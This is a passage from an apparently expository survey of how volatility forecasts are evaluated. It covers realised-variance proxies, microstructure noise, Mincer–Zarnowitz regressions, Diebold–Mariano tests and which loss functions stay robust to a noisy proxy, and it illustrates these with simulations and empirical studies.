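Trading frictions normally make a realised measure less useful as a predictor, but Chaker and Meddahi (2013), in the Bank of Canada working paper *Volatility Forecasting when the Noise Variance Is Time-Varying*, show how they can help. Because bid-ask spreads widen in volatile markets, they let the variance of the microstructure noise in each price be a + bσ², where σ² is the true variance at that moment. The noise is a guide to volatility only if b is positive, because its variance then rises and falls with σ².

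Noise enters every intraday return twice, at the start and at the end of the interval, so it adds up over the day. With m returns, the expected realised variance is

2ma + (1 + 2mb) × integrated variance

In one simulation, with 1,440 returns a day and b equal to 0.0035, the noise-inflated measure comes to about 2.75 plus 11 times the integrated variance. It averaged 9.79, against a true average of 0.64. A regression can correct for both constants, and the measure explained 95 per cent of the variation in the next day's integrated variance, compared with 65 per cent for pre-averaging, which smooths prices to remove the noise.

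They then studied trades in the aluminium company Alcoa from January 2009 to March 2011. Their proxy was a realised variance calculated from returns taken every 300 trades. The realised variance from every available trade averaged 11.54, about 50 per cent more than the proxy's 7.65. It still explained 70 per cent of the variation in the next day's proxy, against 61 per cent for pre-averaging. In a simulated market for one-day options, where traders used different measures to set their prices, the trader using it also made the highest profit. These results cover one stock over little more than two years. The percentage of variation explained also ignores errors in level, so a forecaster would have to adjust the every-trade measure before using it as a variance forecast.

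A biased intraday measure can still serve as a predictor, because the regression that builds the forecast can rescale it using past data. The same measure would be a bad proxy for evaluating forecasts, because the loss function does not rescale it. If the conditional variance were 7.65 and the proxy averaged 11.54, squared error would favour a forecast of 11 over a correct forecast of 7.65.

### Daily and intraday data in each role

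Since the two roles are separate, a study can use daily or intraday data in either one.

| | Score uses daily returns | Score uses intraday data |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast uses daily returns | Chang: GARCH models for the Nikkei 225 | Andersen and Bollerslev: GARCH for two exchange rates |
| Forecast uses intraday data | Chang: realised EGARCH for the Nikkei 225 | Bollerslev and colleagues: HAR and HARQ for US stocks |

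The score in the left column is the likelihood of the daily returns, or how probable each model made them. Under a normal distribution, each day contributes −½(log x + r²/x) to the log-likelihood, apart from a constant, where x is the variance forecast and r is the return. The expression in parentheses is QLIKE in Patton's form, with the squared return as proxy, so comparing models by this likelihood is equivalent to comparing them by QLIKE with squared returns. Chang also scored the forecasts with losses that are robust to noise in the proxy.

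### Recent contests

Most recent comparisons belong in the bottom right cell. The broadest is *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (July 2026), which compares 17 models on 40 US stocks, five currency pairs and five futures contracts, with data to January 2026. Nine are foundation models, which are neural networks trained on large collections of series from fields such as weather and energy and then used to forecast a new series without training on it. The other eight are econometric models, re-estimated daily on the previous 1,000 days. The benchmark is log-HAR, which is HAR applied to the logarithm of volatility.

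One day ahead, the best foundation model, Tiny Time Mixers, had a QLIKE 1.6 per cent lower than log-HAR's, averaged over the 50 assets. Two larger foundation models, TimesFM 2.5 and Sundial, matched log-HAR, as did plain HAR, while the QLIKE of the worst, Lag-Llama, was 54 per cent higher. The small lead of Tiny Time Mixers came mostly from the level of its forecasts. All the models underestimated variance on average, and adjusting for this removed the lead at the one-day horizon. Without the adjustment, the lead was worth about 0.02 per cent of wealth a year, before trading costs, to an investor who keeps volatility constant. A perfect forecast would have been worth nearly 0.5 per cent. Some of the foundation models may also have been trained on data from the test period.

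HARQ did badly in this comparison, with a QLIKE 26 per cent above log-HAR's. Most of the gap came from the estimation method, since the QLIKE of a HAR regression fitted the same way was 19 per cent above log-HAR's. Before March 2020, HARQ and two similar extensions of HAR had the lowest QLIKE, but afterwards they were among the least accurate. The suggested reason is that realised quarticity is itself noisy, especially in volatile periods, so the correction can add error.

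*A machine learning approach to volatility forecasting* (2026) suggests the opposite about volatile periods. Plain HAR had a lower squared error than its extensions in the main test, but the extensions did clearly better when the training set was cut to 1,000 days. The shorter training set moved the 2008 financial crisis into the test period, where HARQ's correction may have mattered more. The two explanations are hard to reconcile, although the choice of loss may be part of the answer, because after the noisiest days in the Dow stocks HARQ did better than HAR on squared error but worse on QLIKE. In *A practical guide to harnessing the HAR volatility model*, Clements and Preve found that simple changes to the estimator, the data transformation or the combination of forecasts beat both HAR and HARQ for the S&P 500 and 26 stocks. Correcting measurement error in the predictor is sound in theory,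 but the gain from HARQ's correction is small enough that the choice of sample and estimation method can reverse it.

Machine-learning models fitted to volatility data face a similar problem. *Predicting Realized Variance Out of Sample* tested regressions with many predictors, factor models and combinations of models on all firms in the S&P 500 from 1993 to 2019. Clearly beating the benchmarks on standard losses was hard, but small improvements in those losses still led to economically significant gains in the returns of option portfolios built on the forecasts.

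Even large differences in loss can be hard to confirm. In the 50-asset comparison, a HAR model with an added term for price jumps had an average QLIKE 18 per cent above log-HAR's. Yet it was significantly worse on only 11 of the 50 assets by the Diebold–Mariano test, even with more than 1,700 daily forecasts for each.

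## What intraday data add to the evaluation

In the early 1990s, GARCH models fitted to past returns had highly significant estimates. These implied that shocks to volatility fade slowly, which should make the next day's volatility easy to forecast. Yet the models seemed to forecast poorly, because their forecasts explained almost none of the variation in the squared returns that followed.

Researchers usually measured this with a Mincer–Zarnowitz regression, which relates the outcome to the forecast:

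r²_{t+1} = a + b · x_t + error

If the forecast equals the conditional variance, a is 0 and b is 1. The regression's R² is the share of the variation in squared returns that the forecasts explain, and many researchers used it to gauge how predictable volatility is. Andersen and Bollerslev list published values of 0.024 for daily returns on the mark–dollar exchange rate, 0.039 for weekly returns on the S&P 100, and 0.001 to 0.045 for weekly returns on five dollar exchange rates. Researchers had dismissed the models' forecasts because of such low values.

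### Two exchange rates, 1987 to 1993

Andersen and Bollerslev first reproduced the puzzle with GARCH models fitted to daily returns on the mark–dollar and yen–dollar rates from October 1987 to September 1992. The coefficients on today's variance and today's squared return were 0.898 and 0.068 for the mark, and 0.844 and 0.104 for the yen. Keeping these parameters fixed, they forecast the variance of each of the 260 weekdays from October 1992 to September 1993. The forecasts explained 4.7 per cent of the variation in squared returns for the mark and about 2.5 per cent for the yen.

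Those figures use days from noon to noon, Greenwich Mean Time. With days from midnight to midnight, they fall to 2.1 and 1.2 per cent. This shift halved the measured accuracy without changing how volatility behaves.

Even a perfect variance forecast can explain little of the variation in squared daily returns. Suppose tomorrow's variance is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, and the forecaster always knows which. The forecasts then have a variance of 0.25. If returns are normally distributed with mean zero given the day's variance, squared returns have a variance of 2.75, because the random shock in each return adds variation. The perfect forecasts therefore explain 0.25/2.75, or about 9 per cent, of the variation in squared returns.

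Larger swings in volatility raise this share, but never above one third. With normal shocks, the expected fourth power of the return is 3E[σ⁴]. If μ is the average variance, the R² of a perfect forecast is

R² = (E[σ⁴] − μ²) / (3E[σ⁴] − μ²)

which is always below one third. For other distributions the 3 becomes the kurtosis of the shocks, E[z⁴], which is higher when extreme shocks are more common. A kurtosis of 5 lowers the ceiling to one fifth.

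For a GARCH model with fraction α on today's squared return and β on today's variance, the formula reduces to

R² = α² / (1 − β² − 2αβ)

If the estimated models were correct, their forecasts would on average reach 0.064 for the mark and 0.096 for the yen. The observed value for the mark, 0.047, is close to this, while the yen figure falls further short. Part of the shortfall may come from weekends and holidays, because the models ignore the higher volatility after a market closure and so predict too much volatility on ordinary days.

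We therefore can't tell from a low R² alone whether a forecast is good or worthless, since both can have one. Telling them apart requires a more accurate measure of the day's volatility.

### From daily to five-minute returns

Andersen and Bollerslev converted their GARCH estimates into a model of a continuously moving price and simulated a million days from it. Because the data were simulated, they knew each day's integrated variance and could compare it with the sum of squared returns over intervals of any length. They then repeated the exercise with the real exchange rates, using 74,880 five-minute returns from the 260 days.

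| Returns per day | Measurement error, simulated mark | R², simulated mark | R², actual mark | R², actual yen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (squared daily return) | 1.138 | 0.063 | 0.047 | 0.025 |
| 3 (eight-hour returns) | 0.381 | 0.151 | 0.133 | 0.095 |
| 24 (hourly returns) | 0.048 | 0.383 | 0.331 | 0.237 |
| 288 (five-minute returns) | 0.004 | 0.483 | 0.479 | 0.392 |
| Integrated variance itself | 0 | 0.495 | – | – |

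The measurement error, which is the average squared gap between the sum of squared returns and the integrated variance, is almost exactly inversely proportional to the number of returns per day. With one return a day, it is nearly seven times the variance of the integrated variance (0.166), so daily squared returns contain far more noise than information about volatility. With five-minute returns, it is about 2.4 per cent of that variance.

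Every row of the last two columns uses the same 260 forecasts for each currency, so better models cannot explain why R² is ten times as high in the fourth row as in the top row for the mark, and more than fifteen times as high for the yen. Earlier work by Hsieh and Fung had pointed in this direction, with R² values of 34 to 55 per cent for daily standard deviations computed from 15-minute returns. But they were modelling those measures directly, and nobody had formally connected such measures to the evaluation of daily forecasts.

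The actual figures for the mark are close to the simulated ones, but the yen's R² is well below its simulated 0.488. Andersen and Bollerslev attribute part of that gap to a few sharp rises in the yen. Dropping the two days with the highest realised variance raises the yen's R² from 0.392 to 0.456. Leaving out awkward days after seeing the results is weak support for a model, but it shows how much an R² from a single year can depend on two days.

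The simulated forecasts leave about half of the variation in volatility unexplained even when they are compared with the integrated variance itself. Better measurement cannot explain that half, which comes from events during day t+1 that nobody could predict at the close of day t and from the limits of a model that uses only daily returns.

### What noise does to the level, the ranking and the test

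The 1998 results concern how accurate a forecast appears. A noisy proxy might also change which of two forecasts ranks higher, or make the difference between them harder to detect. These effects are separate, and correcting one need not help with the others.

Noise lowers every R² by the same factor. If the proxy's error is unrelated to both the integrated variance and the forecast, then

R² against the proxy = R² against integrated variance × Var(IV) / Var(proxy)

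In the simulation for the mark, the squared return has a variance of 0.166 + 1.138 = 1.304, so the factor is 0.127. Multiplying 0.495 by it gives 0.063, the figure in the top row of the table. A forecast with a true R² of 0.40 would score 0.051. The better forecast still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from nearly 10 percentage points to about one.

An unbiased proxy and a loss of the tangent form also preserve the expected ranking by average loss, but noise can still leave the evaluator unable to tell whether an observed gap is due to chance. Noise reduces the test's power, which is the probability that it detects a real difference.

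### Correcting the level

Since the noise lowers R² by a known factor, an evaluator who can estimate the noise can undo its effect. Andersen, Bollerslev and Meddahi (2005), in *Correcting the Errors*, do this with the realised quarticity, RQ, the sum of fourth powers that HARQ also uses. The average error variance of RV from m returns is approximately 2E[RQ]/m, so

Var(IV) ≈ Var(RV) − 2E[RQ]/m

The corrected R² is the ordinary R² multiplied by Var(RV) and divided by this estimate of Var(IV). The corrected average squared error is the ordinary one minus 2E[RQ]/m. In the earlier example with forecasts of 1 and 2, subtracting 0.04 from the errors of 0.08 and 0.68 measured against realised variance gives the true values of 0.04 and 0.64.

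Andersen and colleagues applied the correction to volatility forecasts for three exchange rates, made by regressing realised volatility on its five previous daily values. The realised variances used half-hour returns, so m was 48. For the mark–dollar rate from December 1986 to December 1996, the one-day-ahead R² rose from 0.219 to 0.314, which implies that noise made up about 30 per cent of the variance of RV. For the 596 days after that period, it rose from 0.158 to 0.200. Over ten-day horizons, where daily errors partly cancel, the R² for 1986–1996 rose only from 0.374 to 0.411.

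The derivation assumes that the price path is continuous and that shocks to prices are independent of volatility. Independence is doubtful for stock indices, because volatility tends to rise when prices fall. Allowing for this adds another term to the formula, but for S&P 500 futures from 1990 to 2002 that term was less than a hundredth of 1 per cent of the main correction. The number of intraday returns matters much more. In simulations of 2,500 days, the corrected variance was accurate with half-hour or shorter intervals. It was nearly useless with only the daily return. In one model the true figure was about 0.026, while the middle 90 per cent of estimates ran from 0.006 to 0.046.

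The correction helps readers who want to know how predictable volatility is or to compare studies that used different proxies. It does not help them choose between two forecasts, because it subtracts the same amount from both squared errors and leaves the loss difference as variable as before.

### The Diebold–Mariano statistic

The Diebold–Mariano test divides the average loss difference by its standard error. Let d_{t+1} = L(x_t, y_{t+1}) − L(w_t, y_{t+1}) for a forecast x and its rival w, and let d̄ be the average over n days. The statistic is

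S = √n · d̄ / τ̂

where τ̂² estimates the long-run variance of the loss differences, which allows for correlation between one day's difference and the next. In Holzmann and Klar, τ̂² is the sample variance plus twice the covariance between neighbouring days. If the two forecasts have the same expected loss, S approximately follows the standard normal distribution in large samples. A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is therefore significant at the 5 per cent level, and a positive value means that x has the larger average loss. Hansen and Timmermann (2015), in *Comment*, describe the calculation as essentially a robust t-statistic, and put the test's quick success down to this simplicity and to the wide range of loss functions it accepts.

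A significant result applies to the forecasts as issued, including any errors from estimating their parameters. According to *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, Diebold and Mariano intended their test for comparing forecasts, and there are simpler and more compelling full-sample methods for comparing models.

An unbiased proxy does not change the expected value of d̄ in the formula, so it can make a real difference easier to detect only by reducing τ̂. Part (ii) of Holzmann and Klar's Theorem 2 shows that if the proxy's variance given F_t is no larger than that of the squared return, then the variance of the loss difference is also no larger than it would be with the squared return.

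Since the loss difference is A_t + B_t · y_{t+1}, with A_t and B_t known at the close of day t, its total variance has two parts:

Var(d_{t+1}) = E[B_t² · Var(y_{t+1} | F_t)] + Var(E[d_{t+1} | F_t])

The variance of the loss difference has two parts. The first is the average variance that remains once F_t is known, which shrinks as the proxy becomes more precise. The second is the day-to-day variance of the expected loss difference, which is the same for every unbiased proxy, as part (i) of the theorem implies.

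Studies still use different proxies. *Multivariate GARCH and portfolio variance prediction* (2026) scores forecasts on real data against both squared returns and realised measures. In its simulations, it adds noise to the true covariances to imitate a precise proxy, because generating intraday prices would have been complicated. *Structured SDEs for Realized GARCH* (2026) scores one-day-ahead forecasts of integrated variance against a realised measure.

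### How many days a comparison needs

The gain is easy to calculate in the example with forecasts of 1 and 2, a constant variance of 1.2 and normally distributed returns. Under squared error, the loss difference is 2y − 3, which has a mean of −0.6 and four times the variance of y.

The squared return has a variance of 2 × 1.2² = 2.88, so the daily loss difference has a variance of 11.52 and a standard deviation of about 3.4, more than five times its expected size of 0.6. Ignoring its sign, the expected t-statistic after n days is √n × 0.6/3.39, which reaches 2 when n is 128. Replacing the squared return with realised variance from 78 intraday returns makes the variance 78 times smaller, and the same formula then gives n = 1.6, or about two days.

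Two days are too few to test forecasts, because two observations are not enough to estimate a standard error. The calculation only measures how much information each day provides. Even with an expected t-statistic of 2, the actual statistic would exceed 1.96 only about half the time. An 80 per cent chance of a significant result would require about 250 days of squared returns.

Holzmann and Klar's simulation is closer to what researchers do. The true process is a GARCH model, and four forecasters each make 1,000 one-day-ahead forecasts. One uses GARCH, and the other three use ARCH models in which the variance depends on the last one, two or seven squared returns. The table gives the Diebold–Mariano statistic for each ARCH model against GARCH, where positive values favour GARCH.

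| Rival of GARCH | Squared error, squared returns | Squared error, realised variance | QLIKE, realised variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH with one lag | 0.788 | 3.976 | 5.589 |
| ARCH with two lags | 1.010 | 3.924 | 5.523 |
| ARCH with seven lags | 0.984 | 3.506 | 4.386 |

With squared returns, a thousand days are not enough to separate the true model from a crude approximation. With realised variance from five-minute returns, all three comparisons are significant at the 1 per cent level. Since the statistic grows with the square root of the number of days, a rise from 0.788 to 3.976 has the same effect as using about 25 times as many days of squared returns. The comparison between two of the ARCH models also changes sign. The model with seven lags should be a better approximation than the one with a single lag, but the statistic is −0.193 with squared returns, slightly in favour of the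 single lag, and 2.474 with realised variance, in favour of seven.

These numbers come from one simulated series, so Holzmann and Klar repeated the exercise 500 times with 100 intraday returns a day. Under QLIKE and squared returns, the average statistic for GARCH against the true conditional variance was 1.532, which is not significant. With realised variance, every comparison among the forecasters was significant at the 1 per cent level on average. The statistics were smaller with 13 half-hour returns a day, but the conclusions were much the same.

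Intraday data also help when an evaluator tests a single forecast for errors instead of comparing two. Patton and Sheppard simulated GARCH returns and forecast their variance with a model that had the right average variance but the wrong persistence. They tested whether a = 0 and b = 1 in Mincer–Zarnowitz regressions. With realised variance from 13 intraday returns per day, 100 days gave about the same power as 1,000 days of squared returns.

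Noise also caused false alarms in the small samples. A test at the 5 per cent level should reject a perfect forecast 5 per cent of the time. With 100 days of squared returns, the usual version of the test rejected it 23 per cent of the time, against 9 per cent with 13 intraday returns a day and 7 per cent with 78. After 1,000 days, the rate with squared returns was still 10 per cent. Dividing the regression by the forecast, so that turbulent days count for less, cut the rate from 23 to 11 per cent in the smallest sample. It also raised the test's power about as much as doubling the number of days of squared returns. An evaluator without intraday data can therefore recover some of the lost accuracy and power by using this version of the test.

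### Differences that shrink as the sample grows

Given enough days, any unbiased proxy is sufficient to identify the better forecast, because the average loss difference converges to its expected value. Comparing proxies in theory therefore requires differences that stay hard to detect as the sample grows. Hoga and Dimitriadis study an expected loss difference of δ/√n, which shrinks as the number of days n increases for a fixed δ. The probability of detecting it then approaches a limit that depends on the proxy.

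In the simplest version of their test, this limit depends only on δ²/Ω, where Ω is the long-run variance of the loss differences. Suppose the expected loss difference is 0.1 and the evaluator has 1,000 independent days. If a noisy proxy gives the loss differences a standard deviation of 3, a test at the 5 per cent level detects the expected difference about 18 per cent of the time. A better proxy that lowers the standard deviation to 1 raises this to about 89 per cent.

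Hoga and Dimitriadis also prove that Ω has a lower bound, which it reaches only when the proxy equals the conditional variance, so it cannot reach the bound in practice. Their proof requires certain covariances between the loss differences of different days to vanish in large samples, because a proxy's error on one day might otherwise be related to the forecasts' performance on later days.

In simulations to check the theory on an artificial series with between 50 and 500 observations, the test rejected true hypotheses at about the intended 5 per cent rate, however noisy the proxy was. But with the noisiest proxies, it rejected false hypotheses hardly more often than true ones.

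Their evidence from real data uses forecasts of US economic growth, where the better forecast is known in advance. Forecasts made one quarter ahead should beat forecasts for the same quarter made two or four quarters ahead, since they use more information. Official growth figures are estimates that statisticians revise as more data arrive. Over 1985–2019, the most recent estimates gave stronger evidence for the shorter horizon than the first estimates did in all 12 comparisons. A measure that combines income and spending data, which its developers consider more precise, gave less clear results, with the strongest evidence in only five of the 12. In a sample of about 140 quarters, a proxy that should be more precise does not always give stronger evidence.

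### Why real gains are smaller

The 78-fold gain in the worked example depends on its assumptions. The variance is constant there, so the expected loss difference is the same every day and all the variability comes from the proxy. With real forecasts, the expected loss difference also varies from day to day.

In the earlier case where the conditional variance is 1.2 on nine days out of ten and 3 on the tenth, the average loss difference was −0.24. Even if the evaluator could observe the conditional variance, the loss difference would have a variance of 1.17. The table gives the number of independent days needed for an expected t-statistic of 2, again ignoring its sign.

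| Proxy | Variance always 1.2 | Variance 1.2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared daily return | 128 | 1,301 |
| Realised variance from 13 returns | 10 | 175 |
| Realised variance from 78 returns | 2 | 97 |
| Conditional variance itself | 1 | 81 |

In the right-hand column, intraday data cut the number of days needed by a factor of 13 rather than 78. The first 13 returns provide most of the gain, and at least 81 days are needed whatever the proxy. This may partly explain why a large gap in average QLIKE was significant on so few assets in the recent 50-asset comparison. That comparison already used a realised measure as its proxy, so the remaining uncertainty probably came mostly from the forecasts' uneven performance.

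The example leaves out the surprises in real volatility. In the 1998 simulation for the mark, the average squared error of the GARCH forecast was 1.221 against squared daily returns and 0.084 against integrated variance. Using five-minute returns adds a measurement error of 0.004 to the latter, for a total of about 0.088. The spread of the outcome around the forecast is therefore about 14 times smaller with five-minute returns than with squared daily returns, although the measurement error alone is 288 times smaller. Most of the remaining spread comes from changes in volatility that the forecast missed, which even shorter intervals would not remove.

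Extreme intraday returns reduce the gain further. Holzmann and Klar repeated their simulation with 100 skewed and fat-tailed returns per day, each with a kurtosis of 269.8, compared with 3 for normal returns. The kurtosis of a whole day's return is only 5.67. The variance of the squared daily return is then 4.67σ⁴ and that of realised variance is 2.69σ⁴, compared with 2σ⁴ and 0.02σ⁴ for normal returns. Intraday data therefore make the proxy's variance only 1.7 times smaller instead of 100 times, because a few large moves that nobody could foresee the evening before largely determine the day's realised variance. In the simulation, the power of the test fell for both proxies, and fell more for realised variance.

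Holzmann and Klar compared volatility forecasts for Bitcoin, Ethereum and Ripple from five GARCH-family models, using a moving window of 420 days. Their hourly prices covered 1,261 days from May 2018 to October 2021, and they computed each day's realised variance from 24 hourly returns. With QLIKE, realised variance produced clearly more significant differences between the models than squared returns did for all three currencies. With squared error, the choice of proxy mattered only slightly for Bitcoin.

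When forecasts were scored with QLIKE against realised variance, a GARCH model with separate short-lived and long-lived components did best, followed by the standard GARCH model and then the two ARCH models. Nobody knows the true ranking for these currencies, so more significant results do not by themselves prove that the test has become more accurate. The stronger reason to trust these results is that the same pattern appears in simulations where the true model is known.

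QLIKE separated the models better than squared error did for Bitcoin and Ethereum, as it had in the simulations, but squared error did better for Ripple. Holzmann and Klar call this somewhat surprising and know of no theoretical result showing that QLIKE is the more powerful loss. The theorem on variance covers the choice of proxy for a given loss function and does not compare loss functions.

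## Which loss functions and which targets allow a proxy

An unbiased proxy leaves the expected loss difference between two forecasts unchanged only if the loss function has the tangent form. Absolute error, |x − y|, does not, so an evaluator who uses it with an unbiased proxy can choose the wrong forecast.

Suppose tomorrow's conditional variance is 1 and the return is normally distributed with mean zero. One forecaster issues the correct value, 1.0, and another issues 0.5. Their absolute errors against the conditional variance are 0 and 0.5. Against the squared return, the expected absolute error is 0.968 for the correct forecast and 0.858 for the wrong one. More days of data do not correct this ranking, because the average loss difference converges to 0.11 in favour of the wrong forecast.

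The reversal happens because the squared return has a skewed distribution. Its average is 1, but half of all squared returns are below 0.45, and a few large ones pull the average up. Expected absolute error is lowest at the median of the proxy, so a forecast of 0.45 would score best. Expected squared error is lowest at the mean, so it ranks the two forecasts correctly, at 2.00 for the forecast of 1.0 and 2.25 for 0.5.

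Patton showed that absolute error can favour inferior forecasts, and calculated the distortion for commonly used losses. Researchers had used absolute error because a few extreme days can dominate an average of squared errors, and a loss that grows more slowly reduces their influence.

### The size of the distortion

Volatility is often quoted as a standard deviation, so squared error on standard deviations, (√x − √y)², is a popular loss for a variance forecast x and a proxy y. Its expected value is lowest when √x equals the average of √y, which makes x lower than the average of y whenever y varies. If the proxy is equally likely to be 0.25 or 2.25, its mean is 1.25, but its square roots average 1, so the expected loss is lowest at a forecast of 1.

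For normal returns and constant variance within the day, Patton approximates the favoured forecast by

(1 − 1/(2m) + 1/(16m²)) · σ²

where m is the number of intraday returns in the proxy. This comes to 0.56 of the true variance for the squared daily return, 0.96 for 13 returns and 0.99 for 78. The approximation is rough for a single return, where the exact figure is 2/π, or 0.64. Fat tails increase the distortion. If returns follow a Student's t distribution with six degrees of freedom, the exact figure falls to 0.56.

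The table gives the favoured forecast as a multiple of the true variance. The last column comes from Patton and Sheppard, who simulated a price whose volatility has a slow and a fast component and can rise abruptly.

| Loss | Squared daily return | 13 returns | 78 returns | 78 returns, two-component volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, (y − x)², and QLIKE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
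| Squared error on standard deviations | 0.56 (exactly 0.64) | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| Squared error on logarithms | 0.28 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.41 |
| Squared proportional error, (y/x − 1)² | 3.00 | 1.15 | 1.03 | 6.70 |
| Absolute error | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.35 |
| Absolute proportional error | 2.36 | 1.10 | 1.02 | 2.98 |

In the simple setting, five-minute data remove almost all of the distortion, and Patton and Sheppard found nearly the same figures in two other models with smoother volatility. In the two-component model, the distortion is still large with 78 returns, probably more because the day's integrated variance is very uncertain at the close of day t than because of measurement error. Sampling prices more often does not reduce that uncertainty.

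In the court ruling example, quadratic variation is either 0.5 or 2.5 and the conditional variance is 1.5. The same effect occurs there even if the evaluator measures quadratic variation perfectly. Expected squared error on standard deviations is lowest for a variance forecast of 1.31, and expected absolute error is the same for every forecast from 0.5 to 2.5.

Recent studies still use these losses. *Weekend Crypto Volatility and Monday Market Risk* (2026) reports squared error on standard deviations beside QLIKE, while *Forecasting Global Equity Volatility* (2026) uses squared and absolute errors on the volatility scale as its main measures and QLIKE as a secondary one. These choices are valid if the aim is to forecast realised volatility itself, since the evaluator then observes the target. Squared error on standard deviations correctly ranks forecasts of the average square root of realised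 variance, but the winner may not be the better forecast of the conditional variance. Patton similarly accepts a distorting loss for forecast users whose own costs follow it, because they need some quantity other than the conditional variance.

### Why some losses survive noise

Peter Hansen and Asger Lunde showed in 2006 that it is sufficient that the second derivative of the loss with respect to the proxy, ∂²L/∂y², does not depend on the forecast. To a first approximation, noise in an unbiased proxy raises the expected loss by half of this derivative times the variance of the noise. If the derivative is the same for every forecast, the noise adds the same amount to each expected loss, and that amount cancels when one expected loss is subtracted from another.

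The curvature is 2 for squared error and 1/y² for QLIKE, and neither expression contains x. For squared proportional error it is 2/x², so noise costs a high forecast less than a low one. With a true variance of 1 and the squared return as proxy, the expected loss is

((1 − x)² + 2) / x²

which equals 2 for the correct forecast and 0.67 for a forecast of 3. Squared error on standard deviations has the opposite fault, because its curvature increases with the forecast and noise therefore penalises high forecasts more. Patton proves the general rule for smooth losses. If the curvature rises with the forecast, the favoured forecast is too low, and if it falls, the favoured forecast is too high.

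Patton then identified every loss function that qualifies. They are exactly the losses of the tangent form, apart from an added term that depends only on the proxy and so cancels in any comparison. The earlier proof showed that this form is sufficient. To show that it is necessary, Patton noted that a loss that always ranks forecasts correctly must make the conditional variance the best forecast. For this to hold under any distribution of the proxy, the slope of the loss with respect to the forecast must be (y − x) times a negative function of x alone. Integrating that slope gives the tangent form.

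Infinitely many loss functions meet the requirement. Squared error and QLIKE are the best known, partly because squared error is the only one that depends solely on the forecast error, y − x, and QLIKE is the only one that depends solely on the ratio y/x (in both cases up to a constant factor).

Squared error and QLIKE also give rankings that do not depend on the units of measurement, which not every member of the class does. Patton gives an example with a true variance of 1, forecasts of 1/3 and 3/2, and a loss with φ″(x) = log(1 + x). The expected loss difference is −0.0087, which favours the lower forecast. Doubling the variance and both forecasts, as a change of units would, changes the difference to +0.0061, which favours the higher one. The only members whose rankings do not depend on units are those with φ″(x) = x^b, where b = 0 gives squared error and b = −2 gives QLIKE. When b is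 negative, the loss penalises a forecast that is too low more heavily than one that is too high by the same amount, and when b is positive it does the reverse.

### Keeping the size of the gap

Hoga and Dimitriadis prove that ranking forecasts correctly with a proxy requires the same loss functions as exact robustness, which means that the proxy leaves the expected loss difference unchanged. Their proof does not assume in advance which feature of the distribution the forecasters predict.

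The argument is a cycle of implications that starts and ends with tangent losses. A tangent loss is exactly robust because its loss difference is linear in the proxy. An exactly robust loss ranks correctly. If a loss ranks correctly with every unbiased proxy, its best forecast must be the same for all of them. Unbiased proxies need only have the same mean, so the best forecast must be the mean. Finally, only tangent losses have the mean as their best forecast.

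The proof drops several of Patton's technical conditions, such as a smooth loss function. Hoga and Dimitriadis find the resulting contrast with estimation surprising. Outliers hardly move the median, so it is more robust than the mean in estimation, but only the mean is robust in forecast evaluation with noisy data.

They also tested absolute error in a case that should suit it. The simulated outcomes and the noise in the proxy were both symmetric, so the mean and the median coincided and noise did not shift the best forecast. One forecast was right on average but had a random error with a variance of 0.70, and the other was always 0.8 too low. The two had the same expected absolute error against the true outcomes. Against a proxy whose noise had half the variance of the outcomes, the second forecast's expected absolute error was 0.005 lower. In samples of 5,000 to 20,000 forecasts, the test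 rejected the true hypothesis of a tie too often, and more often as the sample grew.

An error of 0.005 would probably go unnoticed in a typical volatility study of about a thousand days. The squared return is a much worse case because its noise is skewed and has a variance equal to twice the square of the variance it measures. Hoga and Dimitriadis note that researchers have used absolute error to rank forecasts of inflation, economic growth and integrated variance, and they advise extreme caution in interpreting those rankings.

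### Two valid losses, two winners

In *Volatility forecasts, proxies and loss functions*, Reschenhofer, Mangat and Stark (2020) object to the common practice of using only losses that are robust to noise in the proxy. They show that two such losses may rank the same forecasts in completely contradictory ways.

Squared error and QLIKE can rank two forecasts differently even when the true variance is known. If the true variance is 1 and the forecasts are 0.5 and 1.6, the squared errors are 0.25 and 0.36, which favor the forecast of 0.5. The QLIKE losses are 0.31 and 0.10, which favor the forecast of 1.6. Proxy noise does not cause this disagreement, because both comparisons use the true variance and an unbiased proxy would give the same expected gaps. The rankings differ because both forecasts are wrong and the two loss functions penalize their errors differently.

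Loss functions can also rank forecasts differently because they weight days differently. Suppose the variance is 1 on nine days out of ten and 10 on the tenth. One forecaster is exactly right on calm days but predicts 8 on turbulent ones, and a rival predicts 1.5 on calm days and is exactly right on turbulent ones. The rival has the lower average squared error (0.23 against 0.40), but the first forecaster has a much lower average QLIKE loss (0.003 against 0.065), because a 50 per cent error adds as much to QLIKE on a calm day as on a turbulent one.

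Patton found a disagreement in real data, using 2,500 daily forecasts of the variance of IBM's stock returns from 1994 to 2003. One forecast was the average squared return over the previous 60 days. The other followed RiskMetrics, a widely used rule that adds 0.94 times the previous variance forecast to 0.06 times the latest squared return. The table gives the Diebold–Mariano statistics, with positive values favouring RiskMetrics.

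| Loss | Squared daily return | 65-minute returns | 15-minute returns | 5-minute returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | −0.59 | −0.80 | −0.03 | −0.13 |
| QLIKE | 1.94 | 2.21 | 2.73 | 2.41 |

RiskMetrics was significantly better than the 60-day average by QLIKE with all three realised variances, while squared error slightly favoured the 60-day average with every proxy. The squared-error differences are too close to zero to be strong evidence of a true reversal. The example does show that a study's conclusion can depend on which valid loss it uses, as it did for HARQ after the noisiest days in the Dow stocks.

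According to *Evaluating Range Value at Risk Forecasts* (2019), valid losses can rank forecasts differently if neither forecaster's information includes all of the other's, if the models are wrong, or if the sample is small. Holzmann and Eulert show that when two forecasters both make the best use of their data, the better-informed one does better under every valid loss. Real volatility models rarely meet these conditions, so the objection of Reschenhofer and colleagues applies to most practical comparisons.

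### Choosing among valid losses

*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) shows that forecasts can be compared under all valid losses at once, because every such loss is a weighted sum of simple ones. For the mean, each simple loss has a threshold θ. It is zero if the forecast and the outcome lie on the same side of θ, and otherwise it equals the distance between the outcome and θ. A tangent loss gives each threshold the weight φ″(θ). Squared error weights all thresholds equally, while QLIKE weights them by 1/θ², which puts most of the weight on low variances.

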